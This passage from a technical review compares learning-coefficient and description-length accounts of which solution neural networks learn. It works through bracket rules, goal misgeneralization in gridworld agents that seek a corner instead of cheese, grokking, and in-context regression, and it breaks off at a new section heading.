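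This intervention is much larger than the small weight changes that define an LLC, so it doesn't prove that both rules occur in the same neighbourhood. But it shows that a network can keep its behaviour on the training strings after a change that alters its behaviour on other strings. An experimenter would have to run the sampled networks on the test strings, as the earlier checklist recommends, before treating a network's LLC as the LLC of its rule.

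*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) found something similar in transformers that form English questions. Pruning a network trained on ambiguous sentences could extract one part that always moved the correct auxiliary and another that always moved the first one. Both parts remained available through most of training, even as the whole network came closer to the correct rule. When 10,000 sentences that fit only the correct rule were added to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, pruning no longer found the part that moved the first auxiliary. So a network labeled "hierarchical" after ambiguous training may still contain the first-auxiliary rule.

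### Could a different code explain the result?

A supporter of description length could replace fixed rule lengths with a code that depends on the training data. A two-part code that transmits only the labels won't help, because both rules predict every label in all three datasets, so the difference in length stays at ΔK. The weight-based code of Urdshals and colleagues would respond to new strings, but it just reproduces λ.

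A more promising option is a code that describes the training examples themselves as well as their labels. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* uses one to compare two grammars, one in which each verb agrees with its subject and one in which it agrees with the most recent noun. Each grammar's score is a prior that favours small grammars multiplied by the probability that the grammar gives to the training sentences. For a language with 18 types of sentence, the grammars are about the same size, with 21 production rules for subject agreement and 22 for agreement with the most recent noun. For a language with 180 types, they need 38 and 63 rules respectively. The training sentences fit both grammars in both cases, but with 180 types the subject-agreement grammar gives a much shorter description. In the study, transformers' tendency to generalise hierarchically was associated with the score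 of this grammar, which is the hierarchical one.

The same idea might explain a result in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024). Its transformers learned to copy statements and to form questions from ambiguous examples. When no copied statement had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" in the example above, none of 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When every copied statement had one, the networks strongly favoured that rule. All of the networks scored 100% on inputs like those in training. The lengths of the question rules didn't change, but the length of the shortest description of the questions and copied statements together may have.

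It is less clear that a code of this type would fit the bracket results. An almost nested string is a nested string followed by `))`, so a grammar for nested strings describes it very concisely. Adding thousands of these strings should, if anything, make that grammar more useful and so favour Nested. Instead, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. Some other code might do better, but its supporter would have to write it down and compute which rule it favours on each dataset before seeing the retrained networks' results. Someone with enough freedom to choose the code afterwards could fit any of the outcomes.

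## A proxy goal and an intended goal in a gridworld

A network that sorts bracket strings does not pursue goals, so evidence about learned goals has to come from agents. The standard example is the cheese maze, which Langosco and colleagues built for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They expected an agent to pick up a proxy goal when it is easier to learn, either because it uses features that the network's inductive bias favours or because it brings reward more often. They did not measure simplicity by learning coefficient or by description length.

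CoinRun, another of their games, shows why it can be hard to say which goal an agent has learned. The agent runs through a level to a coin that is always at the right-hand end, and it learned to run to the end and ignore the coin. It had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted reward. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the critic's predictions peaked just before the wall. "Move right" and "go to the wall" may differ in length, so an experimenter measuring the rule length of the learned goal has to specify whether it describes the actor or the critic.

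### How many levels have to tell the goals apart

In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the learned goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, found that spreading coins over the last 20% of every level was also enough. The maze agent needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5 by 5 region. The network went to the corner in some test mazes and to the cheese in others. A single network can follow a mixture of the two goals, which complicates any theory that treats them as separate solutions.

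Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels, α, from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. Their mazes were 13 by 13 squares with walls placed at random. Until α reached about 10%, ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, still produced agents that navigated well but went to the corner instead of the intended goal.

The alternative was to let a second process choose the levels. It stores the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and replays them. An agent that seeks the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so levels of that kind soon fill much of the store. With every method of this type, agents learned the right goal at an α of 1%, and with some they did so at lower values. These methods work by changing the training mix, so we can't infer from their success which kind of simplicity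 led agents to the corner. We can't infer it from the threshold for ordinary training either, because both theories predict that a simpler proxy will persist for longer when the levels that penalise it are rarer.

### Two goals of equal length

One variant of the game holds rule length fixed. The maze contains a cheese and a dish, usually on the same square, and the agent earns its reward by reaching the cheese. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the dish" are equally long in any language that treats the two objects alike. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, one of which marks the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of identical channels that marked the dish. When only one channel marked it, all the methods were fairly robust even at small α. Adding more made ordinary training significantly more likely to produce agents that seek the dish.

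λ can't explain this, though it might look like an effect of degeneracy at equal rule length. When the cheese and the dish share a square, all their channels are identical, so the first layer of the network depends only on the sum of the weights it gives them. If a cheese-seeker ignores the dish, moving its cheese weights to a dish channel produces a dish-seeker that behaves identically on every such level. Any change to the weights of one network has an exact counterpart in the other, so the two have the same λ. Extra dish channels only add free directions, which contribute nothing to λ for either goal.

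So neither measure of simplicity distinguishes the goals on the ambiguous levels, but the number of channels still affects which goal the agent learns. A plausible reason is that the agent learns a goal faster when more channels encode its object. If each of six dish channels receives the same update as the one cheese channel, the total weight on the dish grows six times as fast.

### From loss to regret

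Elliott and colleagues supply the theory that connects the cheese game to λ. In supervised learning, the training examples don't depend on the network, but an agent produces its own examples by acting. Its behaviour changes as it learns, so episodes from early in training may provide little information about a later policy.

The solution is to reweight the episodes. Let g be the shortfall of an episode, meaning the best return attainable from its starting position minus the return it earned. To estimate the regret of a policy with weights w from n recorded episodes, take

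G_n(w) = average of g × (probability of the episode under w / its probability under the policy that produced it)

If the old policy produced an episode with probability 0.2 and the new one would produce it with probability 0.1, the episode gets a weight of 0.1/0.2, or one half. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel, so the ratio depends only on the agent's choices. On average, G_n(w) equals the true regret. Elliott and colleagues replace the loss in the posterior with this estimate and prove that, near a suitable solution, the free energy formula still holds with the estimate as its first term.

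The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting position. This fails in a game of chance, because a lucky episode can earn more than the best policy's average return. Luck would then add noise to the estimated regret of the best policies, which could obscure the λ log n term. The assumption holds if the environment is deterministic, as the gridworld is, and the network can represent an optimal policy. The November 2026 revision of the paper corrects an earlier statement of this assumption.

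For a policy that isn't optimal, the theorem also requires that the weights be at a local minimum of the regret and that a further condition be verified there. The corner policy probably isn't at a local minimum if any training levels have the cheese elsewhere. If the cheese is directly to the right of the mouse, for example, raising the probability of moving right from zero to 1% increases the expected return and so lowers the regret. Training may still become very slow there, because the policy almost never takes the move that would reveal the improvement. But such a plateau is not the local minimum that the theorem requires.

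### Three phases in an open grid

The experiment uses an 11 by 11 grid with walls only around the edge. The mouse starts on a random square. The cheese is on a random square with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, discounted for each step taken. The policy is a convolutional network, which scans the grid with small filters. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a method that makes moves more probable if reward followed them, in batches of 9,600 episodes. They used no critic, which avoids the ambiguity of CoinRun. The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

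The experiments varied α and used discount factors of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The main measurements used 25 networks trained from different random starts, with α at 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98. The networks tended to stay with one policy for a long time and then change quickly to another. The table adds a rule length for each policy, measured in a small language invented for this report. The language has eleven symbols of 4 bits each, which stand for the four moves, a random choice, "if", "or", and four facts about where the mouse and the cheese are.

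| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Rule for moving | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up or left at random | 28 | random: up, left | 12 bits |
| 2 | to the corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | if the cheese is to the left or the mouse is at the top, left; otherwise up | 24 bits |
| 3 | to the cheese | 329 | if the cheese is to the left, left; if to the right, right; if above, up; otherwise down | 40 bits |

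The LLC estimates had a spread of only 5.7 in the first phase. Elliott and colleagues detected all three phases in 23 of the 25 runs. With other settings of α and the discount factor, networks skipped some phases. When α is 1, the corner is no better than any other square, so the phases that favour it do not occur. When α is 0, the network gains nothing by leaving the corner policy. A few runs also had another phase, in which the mouse behaved optimally only when the cheese was on one side of it.

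When written as rules for moving, the three policies get longer in the same order as their LLCs rise, so the sequence fits both theories. Their order by length could change if they were written as descriptions of goals instead, because "the corner, through the cheese if convenient" names two targets and is arguably longer than "the cheese". But a supporter of the description-length theory could reasonably choose rules for moving, so the order of the phases can't refute that theory.

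### Does the free energy formula predict the phases?

The match with the learning coefficient is also weaker than the rising LLCs suggest. For an α of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, one can work out the regret of each idealised policy directly from the layout of the grid. It is about 0.51 for phase 1, 0.37 for phase 2 and zero for phase 3. Putting these values and the mean LLCs into the formula gives the free energies after 5,000 episodes:

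| Phase | n × regret | LLC × ln n | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,560 | 240 | 2,800 |
| 2 | 1,870 | 1,070 | 2,940 |
| 3 | 0 | 2,800 | 2,800 |

At this point phases 1 and 3 have equal free energy, and phase 2 has more. Phase 1 has the lowest free energy with fewer episodes and phase 3 has the lowest with more, so phase 2 never has the lowest. By these estimates, the posterior should shift directly from moving randomly to going to the cheese, but almost every network spent a period going to the corner.

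An appendix to the paper gives similar evidence. To show that the LLC is not just a rescaled version of the regret, Elliott and colleagues compared how much the LLC rose per unit of extra return in the two transitions. The ratios differed significantly (t = 4.74 over 23 runs), and the ratio appears to have been larger in the first transition. A larger first ratio is the condition under which the middle phase never has the lowest free energy.

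However, this conclusion depends on uncertain LLC values. An earlier version of the paper reports means of 31, 107 and 562 for slightly different networks and settings. With those values, phase 2 would have the lowest free energy for a while. Whether the free energy formula allows or rules out the corner phase therefore depends on the estimate for phase 3, which has ranged from 329 to 562.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Five thousand episodes are about half of the first training batch. Elliott and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the number of training steps before the move from phase 1 to phase 2:

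steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1h

where h is 1/(1 − discount factor), a measure of how far ahead the agent looks. For an α of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, this gives about 990 steps, or 9.5 million episodes. The gap alone isn't decisive, because the unit of reward is arbitrary. Dividing all rewards by a thousand would divide the regrets by a thousand and delay the predicted switch accordingly.

The signs of the coefficients in the fitted formula are more informative, since they don't depend on the unit. The close fit (R² = 0.993) doesn't test the switching-point formula, because Elliott and colleagues chose the coefficients to match the observed times, but the theory does predict their signs. With a longer horizon, wasted steps reduce the return less, so leaving phase 1 saves less regret and the switch should come later, which agrees with the positive coefficient of h. A higher α should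 make the switch come earlier if the gap in λ stays the same. As Elliott and colleagues note, it strengthens the incentive to leave phase 1, because random moves often miss cheese that the phase 2 policy would collect. In the fit, however, the switch comes later, by about 69 steps for every 0.1 added to α.

Because nobody has proved that SGD follows the posterior, Elliott and colleagues rely on a weaker hypothesis, that each sudden change in training reflects a change in the posterior between the same two regions. The LLC should then rise at each transition, and it does. But we would also expect it to rise if a network learned to use more of its input over time.

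### The corner and the cheese at equal regret

A fairer comparison of the two goals uses only levels with the cheese in the corner. The policies of phases 2 and 3 are both optimal there, so neither has an advantage in regret. Elliott and colleagues did estimate LLCs on such levels, although they treat the result as a side issue. The earlier version of the paper gives averages for 23 networks, with the spread in brackets:

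| Phase | LLC on the training mix | LLC on corner levels only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 (3) | 45 (6) |
| 2 | 107 (16) | 103 (34) |
| 3 | 562 (40) | 246 (149) |

The networks had trained with an α of 0.68. When the cheese is always in the corner, the estimate of λ falls by more than half for cheese-seekers, as the dependence of λ on the training distribution would suggest, but hardly changes for corner-seekers.

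On corner levels the corner policy still has the lower average. If the 23 runs are independent, the gap of 143 is more than four times its standard error, but individual runs vary so much that the ranking is far less certain for any one network. The November revision also reports much higher variance on these levels, both within and between runs, and suggests that better sampler settings might reduce it. In many runs the curve still shows a spike or a sudden change of slope when the network moves from phase 2 to phase 3, even though its regret on these levels stays at zero.

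This is the most relevant measurement in the study because it gives the order of the LLCs, which is missing for the bracket rules. Unfortunately, the learning coefficient and rule length both favour the corner, rule length by 16 bits in the language above. When α is zero, where the comparison applies, agents do learn to go to the corner.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization is arguably an effect of this kind. In their account, a policy with the wrong goal can be favored if its lower λ outweighs its higher regret. The equal-regret estimates are consistent with this account, but they would be equally consistent with a preference for short rules unrelated to λ.

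The estimates are also large enough to warrant caution. For the November revision, Elliott and colleagues used an nβ of 1,000 and a pull strength of 200. By definition, an LLC of 329 then means that the sampled networks' average regret was 0.33 higher than the trained network's. The best possible average return in this game is about 0.86, and switching to the corner policy would lower it by 0.37. The samples around a cheese-seeker therefore lost almost as much return on average as if they had all switched to the corner policy. They may well include other policies, and the earlier check of running the sampled networks on test levels would show whether they do.

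### The late fall in the LLC

The late fall in the LLC estimate is one observation that does seem to favour the learning coefficient, because the policy was nearly constant at the time and rule length can't track the change. The fall occurred during phase 3 in every run, and Elliott and colleagues interpret it as SGD moving to simpler representations of the same policy.

A less interesting explanation is that continued training makes the wrong moves less and less likely without changing the preferred ones. This can happen because the last step of the network turns a score for each move into a probability, which is never exactly zero. When a wrong move has a small probability p, a small change to its score alters p by an amount proportional to p. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes the regret about ten times less sensitive to the weights behind that score, so the surface the sampler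 explores is flatter even though the preferred moves are the same.

As with the bracket networks, this can change the estimate without changing λ. With these sampler settings, the formula from Ji and colleagues implies that a direction with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.17 to the estimate, and one with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.02. The overall size of the weights rose steadily during training, which is compatible with growing confidence but doesn't prove it. A simple control would be to rescale the final scores so that early and late networks are equally confident, and then estimate the LLC again. If the estimate no longer fell, the original fall would be due to growing confidence rather than a simpler representation.

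Even a real fall in λ would show only that SGD drifts towards degenerate versions of a policy it has already found. By then the agent has already learned to go to either the corner or the cheese, and a different process could have determined which.

### Making the shorter goal the less degenerate one

The experiment can separate the theories only if the environment gives the shorter goal the higher λ. The corner is a poor target because a fixed preference for "up" and "left" leads there from any square, so the network can ignore most of its input, and few of its weights matter. Making the cheese easier to see would not change that. The proxy needs a target that is easy to describe but that the network can't reach through a fixed preference for certain moves.

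The middle of the room is one candidate, provided that the room's size varies between levels and the agent's view is centred on the mouse. The network then has to compare the mouse's distances to opposite walls. Suppose the mouse moves right when a times the number of free squares on its right exceeds b times the number on its left. In a row of 11 squares, a mouse one square left of the middle has six free squares on its right and four on its left, and one square right of the middle the numbers are reversed. The mouse moves correctly from both squares only if a/b is between 0.67 and 1.5. In a row of 21 squares, the range narrows to between 0.82 and 1.22.

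The intended goal should take longer to describe than the proxy but be easier to carry out with imprecise weights. For example, there could be three kinds of floor mark, and the goal could be the square with at least two of them. In training, the middle square would have all three, and a few decoy squares would have one each. If the network counts marks, the target scores 3 and a decoy scores 1, so the threshold can be anywhere in between. The network can also misread any one mark and still find the target. It then only needs to detect which side of its view the target is on.

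In a language of logical formulas, the middle is the square where left equals right and up equals down, which takes seven symbols. The other goal is "A and B, or A and C, or B and C", which takes eleven. The two formulas use ten different symbols between them, so at 4 bits per symbol their lengths are 28 and 44 bits. A language with a built-in command for majorities could make the other goal's description the shorter one, unless it also had a command for "middle".

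The LLCs have to be measured to see whether they come out in the opposite order, because the margins above affect how much weight space each policy fills at a realistic tolerance but may not change the exponent λ itself. This measurement should come before any test of which goal agents learn, such as the one proposed later. It should follow the earlier checklist and also compare policies that are equally confident in their moves. If the mark-seeking policies then had the lower LLC, the learning coefficient would predict that agents trained on the ambiguous levels learn to follow the marks, while rule length would predict that they learn to go to the middle.

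## When memorizing and general solutions switch

A general rule and a memorized table can also be training-equivalent solutions. This pair is convenient because the experimenter can make the table more complex by adding examples, without changing the rule. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples first and learns the general rule much later. In a type of regression task, by contrast, a transformer starts with a general method and may later replace it with one fitted to the tasks it has seen.

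### The cost of memorizing a table

Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022 in networks that learned small arithmetic tables. The usual task is modular addition, adding two whole numbers below a prime p and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 53, for example, 30 + 40 gives 17, and the full table has p² = 2,809 entries. The network trains on a random part of the table, and the other entries test whether it has learned to add. It soon gets every training entry right while still failing on the others. Its test accuracy jumps only after many more passes through the same examples.

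Each answer is one of p numbers and takes log₂ p bits, so a list of the answers to N training entries takes N log₂ p bits. With p = 53 and 40% of the table used for training, N is 1,124 and the list takes about 6,400 bits. The rule `(a+b)%53` has eight characters, or 64 bits, for any N, so it is shorter than the list once N reaches 12.

The learning coefficient λ depends on the network as well. For this task, the two-layer squaring network of Cullen and colleagues has 2p inputs, H hidden units and p outputs, and it trains on squared error. The N examples have Np outputs between them. If the outputs of a memorizing network respond independently to changes in its weights, each one adds 1/2 to λ:

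memorizing: λ ≈ Np/2

This holds until the network runs out of weights. Each extra example costs p/2, which is 26.5 for p = 53.

Now suppose a general solution uses only h of the H hidden units. Each of those has 3p weights and, with one combination of them free as noted earlier, adds at most (3p − 1)/2. An idle unit adds at most p/2, since keeping its p outgoing weights near zero is enough to keep it idle. In total,

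general: λ ≤ [h(3p − 1) + (H − h)p]/2

The number of examples doesn't appear here. Once N exceeds about H + 2h, the general solution must have the lower λ.

Both theories predict that the general solution will be favored over memorizing once the table is large enough, but for different reasons. Based on rule length, the threshold is twelve examples for every network. Based on the count of λ, the general solution is guaranteed to be favored only above 1,000 examples in a network with 1,024 hidden units, and this figure rises with the width. The figure is an upper bound, so the actual switch could happen with fewer examples.

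Neither theory explains why memorizing comes first. If both solutions fit the training examples equally well, each formula favours the simpler, general one from the start. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that the trade-off between loss and the learning coefficient λ doesn't explain a move to lower complexity at equal loss, although the smaller terms of the free energy might. A simpler explanation is that gradient descent finds the memorizing solution faster.

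### Critical size and compressed size

Varma and colleagues built on that explanation in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023). In their account, a network contains a memorizing circuit and a general one. The general circuit takes longer to learn but produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows. The two circuits are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and memorizing is more efficient below it.

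This led to two predictions, and Varma and colleagues observed both. A network that has already generalized should return to memorizing if it continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, which they call ungrokking. Near the critical size, a network may settle at partial test accuracy (semi-grokking). Ungrokking is the more telling result because the network had already found the general rule, so something in training must favour the memorized table when the table is small.

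However, the paper measured the size of the weights, which is neither λ nor rule length. All three measures of a memorizing solution grow with the table, so a critical size is evidence for the idea they share and doesn't favor one measure over the others.

DeMoss and colleagues came closer to measuring description length in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024). They coarsened a network's weights as far as a fixed tolerance in the loss allowed, then compressed the result like an ordinary file. The compressed size rose while the network memorized and fell as it generalized. It stayed high in networks without regularization, which went on memorizing. But a size obtained by coarsening the weights is probably related to λ, for the reasons given earlier, so both theories would predict this curve too.

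### The LLC during grokking

Later work has measured the LLC itself. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the table for p = 53, from 100 random starts. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The LLC climbed to a peak, then fell as accuracy on the unseen entries rose sharply, even though the estimate used only training examples. Panickssery and Vaintrob had reported similar curves in 2023.

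The memorizing phase therefore has the higher LLC, as the learning-coefficient theory requires. The rule is also more than 6,000 bits shorter than the list, so the result can't separate the theories.

The LLC estimate seems to track more than how steep the loss is. Cullen and colleagues compared it with the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. The two rose and fell together until the network had generalized. Then the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the total curvature began to rise. A network with fewer constrained directions, each of them steeper, would produce this pattern, because steepness adds to the total curvature but not to λ. Steepness still affects the estimate, though. With their sampler settings (nβ = 30 and a pull strength of 5), a direction counts at less than half its proper value if its curvature is below 1/6.

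Taken at face value, the exact formulas make the general solution more complex than the memorizing one, the reverse of what the explanation requires. For the early phase, Cullen and colleagues treat the first layer as frozen at its random starting values, so that only the output layer learns. With p = 53 and H = 1,024 hidden units, this puts λ between about 2,800 and 27,100. For the late phase, they use the formula for a typical solution, H(3p − 1)/2, which gives about 80,900.

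The comparison is unfair because freezing a layer removes two thirds of the weights from the count. The late-phase figure is also too high for this task. It would hold only if the data could distinguish all the quadratic functions the network can express. Each output can add at most 1/2 to λ, so the 2,809 × 53 outputs in the full table limit λ to about 74,400, and the 1,124 training entries limit it to about 29,800. Cullen and colleagues call their formula a generic reference value and acknowledge that a trained network may fall below it. A general solution has the lower λ only if it isn't generic, for example because it leaves many units idle.

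It is unclear whether it does so. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width learned to add. They conclude that a wide network isn't a small solution with redundant units attached. But by the count above, an idle unit can still add as much as p/2 to λ, so λ could grow with width even if the number of units in use stayed the same. The slope would then be about a third as steep as if the added units were in use, but Cullen and colleagues treat their absolute LLC values as depending on the sampler, so the measured slope can't show which explanation is right.

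They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. They measured the severity of grokking by averaging the gap between training and test accuracy over the whole run. Higher learning rates reduced this gap and lowered the peak LLC. This fits the idea that large steps steer training away from complex solutions, but larger steps would also shorten a delay measured in passes through the data, whatever the cause of the delay.

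### Can free energy predict the delay?

If free energy governs the switch, it might also predict how long the switch takes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a hypothesis borrowed from chemistry that the time between memorizing and generalizing grows exponentially with the drop in free energy between the two. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the table for p = 53, and only 168 of them grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the delay tended to rise with the size of the drop, but the fitted line explained little of the variation.

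Even a close fit would have been hard to interpret, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, and a large drop in energy from the first state to the second doesn't slow the reaction. Lakkapragada lists a way to estimate the barrier as future work.

A second test used 60 very small networks that learn to pack several features into a few units and improve in sudden steps. The fitted line sloped the other way, and detecting the steps with a different method reversed the slope again. Lakkapragada calls this test inconclusive.

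Another prediction failed for polynomials, which should have been an easy case. λ should be about half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, and lowest when the inputs covered a narrow range. A likely cause is that high powers of numbers below one barely affect the output, so their coefficients have little effect on the sampler's estimate. For the largest polynomials, with degrees up to about 1,000, the 500 data points were also too few to determine every coefficient. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials can coincide on a limited range, but two different polynomials agree at only a finite number of points.

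Lakkapragada reports in a footnote that, on a task of fitting sine waves, a wide network that memorized the data had a lower LLC than a simple linear model built from sine waves. This result may matter more for separating the theories, because the solution with the shorter rule appears to have the higher λ. A separating experiment needs that kind of conflict, and nobody has found one in modular addition. However, the two models have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't predict what either would learn.

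### From a general method to a memorized list

In the regression task, the two solutions differ in loss. Each training sequence in Carroll and colleagues' experiment contains 16 examples. Each example has eight random numbers and an answer, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a little noise. The eight weights define a task and stay the same throughout a sequence. The transformer must predict each answer in turn by inferring the weights from the earlier examples, which is called in-context learning.

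The training tasks come from a fixed list of M. A transformer can ignore the list and estimate the task's weights by ridge regression, a standard method that works for any task. Or it can memorize the list, check which tasks fit the examples so far, and average over the plausible ones. Memorizing always gives lower loss on training sequences, but it does badly on new tasks.

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step. The main experiment had one run for each value of M. The turning point in the table is the step with the lowest loss on new tasks.

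| Tasks (M) | Course of training | Turning point (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | towards ridge, then to the list | 2,570 |
| 32 | the same | 3,180 |
| 64 | the same | 9,200 |
| 128 | the same | 14,700 |
| 256 | ends between the two | 29,700 |
| 362 or more | to ridge, and stays there | no clear return |

With very few tasks, training went straight to the list.

The explanation uses the trade-off between loss and λ. As the list gets longer, memorizing it gives less of an advantage in loss, because a longer list of random tasks more closely resembles the full range of possible tasks. The λ of the memorizing solution should also grow, because the network has more to store. Ridge should therefore stay favored for longer. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the finished networks, it rose with M among those that had memorized the list. It exceeded the LLC of ridge at about the value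 of M where the detour through ridge first appeared.

This supports the explanation, with two reservations. First, the LLC for ridge comes from networks trained on very many tasks, so the two LLCs refer to different training data. Second, the LLC for the list method stopped rising at about 32 tasks, although the turning points kept moving later. Carroll and colleagues suspect that their transformers only approximate the list method.

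The sampler may be the cause instead. Each task has eight numbers, so a list of tasks stored as ordinary parameters should add about 4 to λ per task, or 128 for 32 tasks and 512 for 128 tasks. At the paper's nβ of 30, an estimate of 512 would require the sampled networks to have an average excess loss of about 17. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of only about 8, so at this setting the estimate could hardly get that high even if λ did.

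The formula also predicts that ridge always eventually loses. Carroll and colleagues found that it survives with 362 or more tasks, and they don't settle why. One possible explanation they give is too little training, but that is inconsistent with the formula if n is the number of training sequences. Five examples are usually enough to identify one task out of 362, whereas ridge still has three of the eight directions to learn. Over the next three predictions, its extra squared error is roughly 3, 2 and 1, or at least 0.37 per prediction averaged over the sequence. After 153.6 million sequences, ridge could still be ahead only if its λ were lower by about 3 million, but no λ in this network can exceed 1.3 million, half the number of weights. Converting squared error into log probability makes the mismatch worse.

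The transformer may be unable to carry out the list method for so many tasks, which is another of their candidate explanations. If it can, training must respond to evidence far more slowly than Bayes' rule does.

### How the Bayesian account prices complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) builds that slowness into its model. It covers the same regression task, a classification task, and an urn game. In the game, the transformer sees a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. The general method counts the balls of each type seen so far and adds one to every count. The memorizing method works out which of the M training urns the balls probably came from.

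They treat the transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two methods' predictions. The weights follow from the odds

ln(odds of memorizing over general) = γ s^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

Here s is the number of training steps and ΔL is the advantage of memorizing in loss. The exponent 1 − α makes evidence accumulate more slowly than the number of steps, in line with the way a network's loss usually falls during training. K is the description length of a method, which they measure as follows:

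1. Write the method as a Python program and strip out comments and unneeded spaces.
2. Add any data it needs, such as the table of tasks, stored as differences between successive numbers.
3. Compress everything with four standard programs and keep the smallest result. The software library that all the methods call doesn't count.
4. Raise this length to the power β.

The first three steps give a rule's length in a fixed language, or at least an upper limit on it. The last step changes the theory. For illustration, 128 tasks of eight numbers at 32 bits each take 32,768 bits. With β = 1 the prior penalty is 32,768 bits, but with β = 0.5 it is only the square root of that, about 181. Wurgaft and colleagues fit β, together with α and γ, to the transformer's predictions rather than deriving it. When they fixed β at 1, which is the ordinary description-length prior, their model penalized memorizing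 far too heavily.

β also depends on the network. Transformers with a wider middle layer memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially as the width grew. The lengths of the Python programs don't change with width, so a pure rule-length theory predicts no difference. Here β has the role that the architecture has in λ. The account is therefore a hybrid, with a rule length that is independent of the network and an exchange rate that isn't.

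The model fits very well with three fitted parameters for each network shape and setting. Each fit covers 11 training runs, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. Across 72 such sets of runs, the averages were an R² of 0.97 for regression, an agreement of 0.92 for classification, and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. Wurgaft and colleagues held back 20% of the combinations of task number and training length for testing, but these lie on the same grid as the ones used for fitting, so the test mostly shows that the model can interpolate.

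The fit is weaker evidence about which complexity measure to use. The compressed size of the list and the λ of an ideal list both grow roughly in proportion to M, so with a free power β, either could produce a smooth curve of the right shape. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that a measure such as the LLC might improve their model.

### Where the two accounts part

| | Carroll and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
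|---|---|---|
| Evidence for memorizing | n ΔL | γ s^(1−α) ΔL |
| Penalty on memorizing | Δλ ln n | ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) |
| Source of the penalty | LLC estimates from trained networks | compressed programs and a fitted power |
| Effect of longer training on the penalty | grows slowly | none |
| Test against data | direction of the trends | numerical fit to predictions |

The difference in how evidence accumulates comes from the loss terms, not the simplicity penalties, since either penalty could go with either loss term. A fair comparison would use the same loss term for both penalties.

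The two predictions usually differ in how they depend on training length, but that difference is small here. The standard urn runs used 6.4 million sequences (100,000 steps of 64), and the longest run used 640 million. Over that range, ln n grows by only 29%. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the switch came later than they predicted at their two largest numbers of tasks, as it would if the penalty grew. They attribute the delay to their learning-rate schedule, whose benefit seemed to fade in long runs. The schedule's effect was certainly unreliable, since in one regression experiment it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

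Varying the number of tasks gives a larger contrast, at least if one takes the LLC estimates literally. Between 32 and 128 tasks, the estimated LLC of the list is flat, so any further delay has to come from the shrinking advantage in loss. By the same kind of count as before, that advantage falls by less than half, so the turning point should come at most slightly more than twice as late. It moved from 3,180 steps to 14,700, a factor of 4.6. A penalty based on the list's compressed size could produce such a delay, since that size roughly quadruples over this range. These turning points therefore count against the LLC *as measured*, but not against λ if the true value for the list kept rising, which is quite possible given the sampler settings.

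With few tasks, the evidence points against description length. In the classification task with 16-dimensional items, memorizing and general methods have nearly the same loss when there are few items to memorize, so complexity should decide between them. Their compressed programs are about equally long, but the transformer strongly favored memorizing. To fit these results, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the length of the general program by five. Their explanation is that looking up and copying a label from the input is harder for a transformer than memorizing a few labels, a difference that Python code doesn't reflect.

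This is the closest either study comes to a test at equal loss, and rule length in the chosen language predicts the wrong result. A theory in which complexity depends on the architecture could accommodate the result. Whether λ predicts it is unknown, because nobody has published LLC estimates for the two solutions in that task. In regression with few tasks, Carroll and colleagues found a lower LLC for the list than for ridge, but the list also has a much lower loss there.

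So far, the grokking experiments favour neither account, and the regression experiments count against the literal form of both. A prior of 2^(−K) penalizes memorizing too much, while λ ln n with one unit of evidence per sequence predicts too early a switch away from ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues got the better numerical fit, but they used a fitted exponent and didn't try λ in its place. The runs of Carroll and colleagues would allow a direct comparison. This would involve re-estimating the LLCs at a higher nβ for both solutions on the same data, compressing the two methods as well, and testing which penalty, with the same loss term, predicts the turning points from 16 to 128 tasks.

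## Training networks to minimize description length directly

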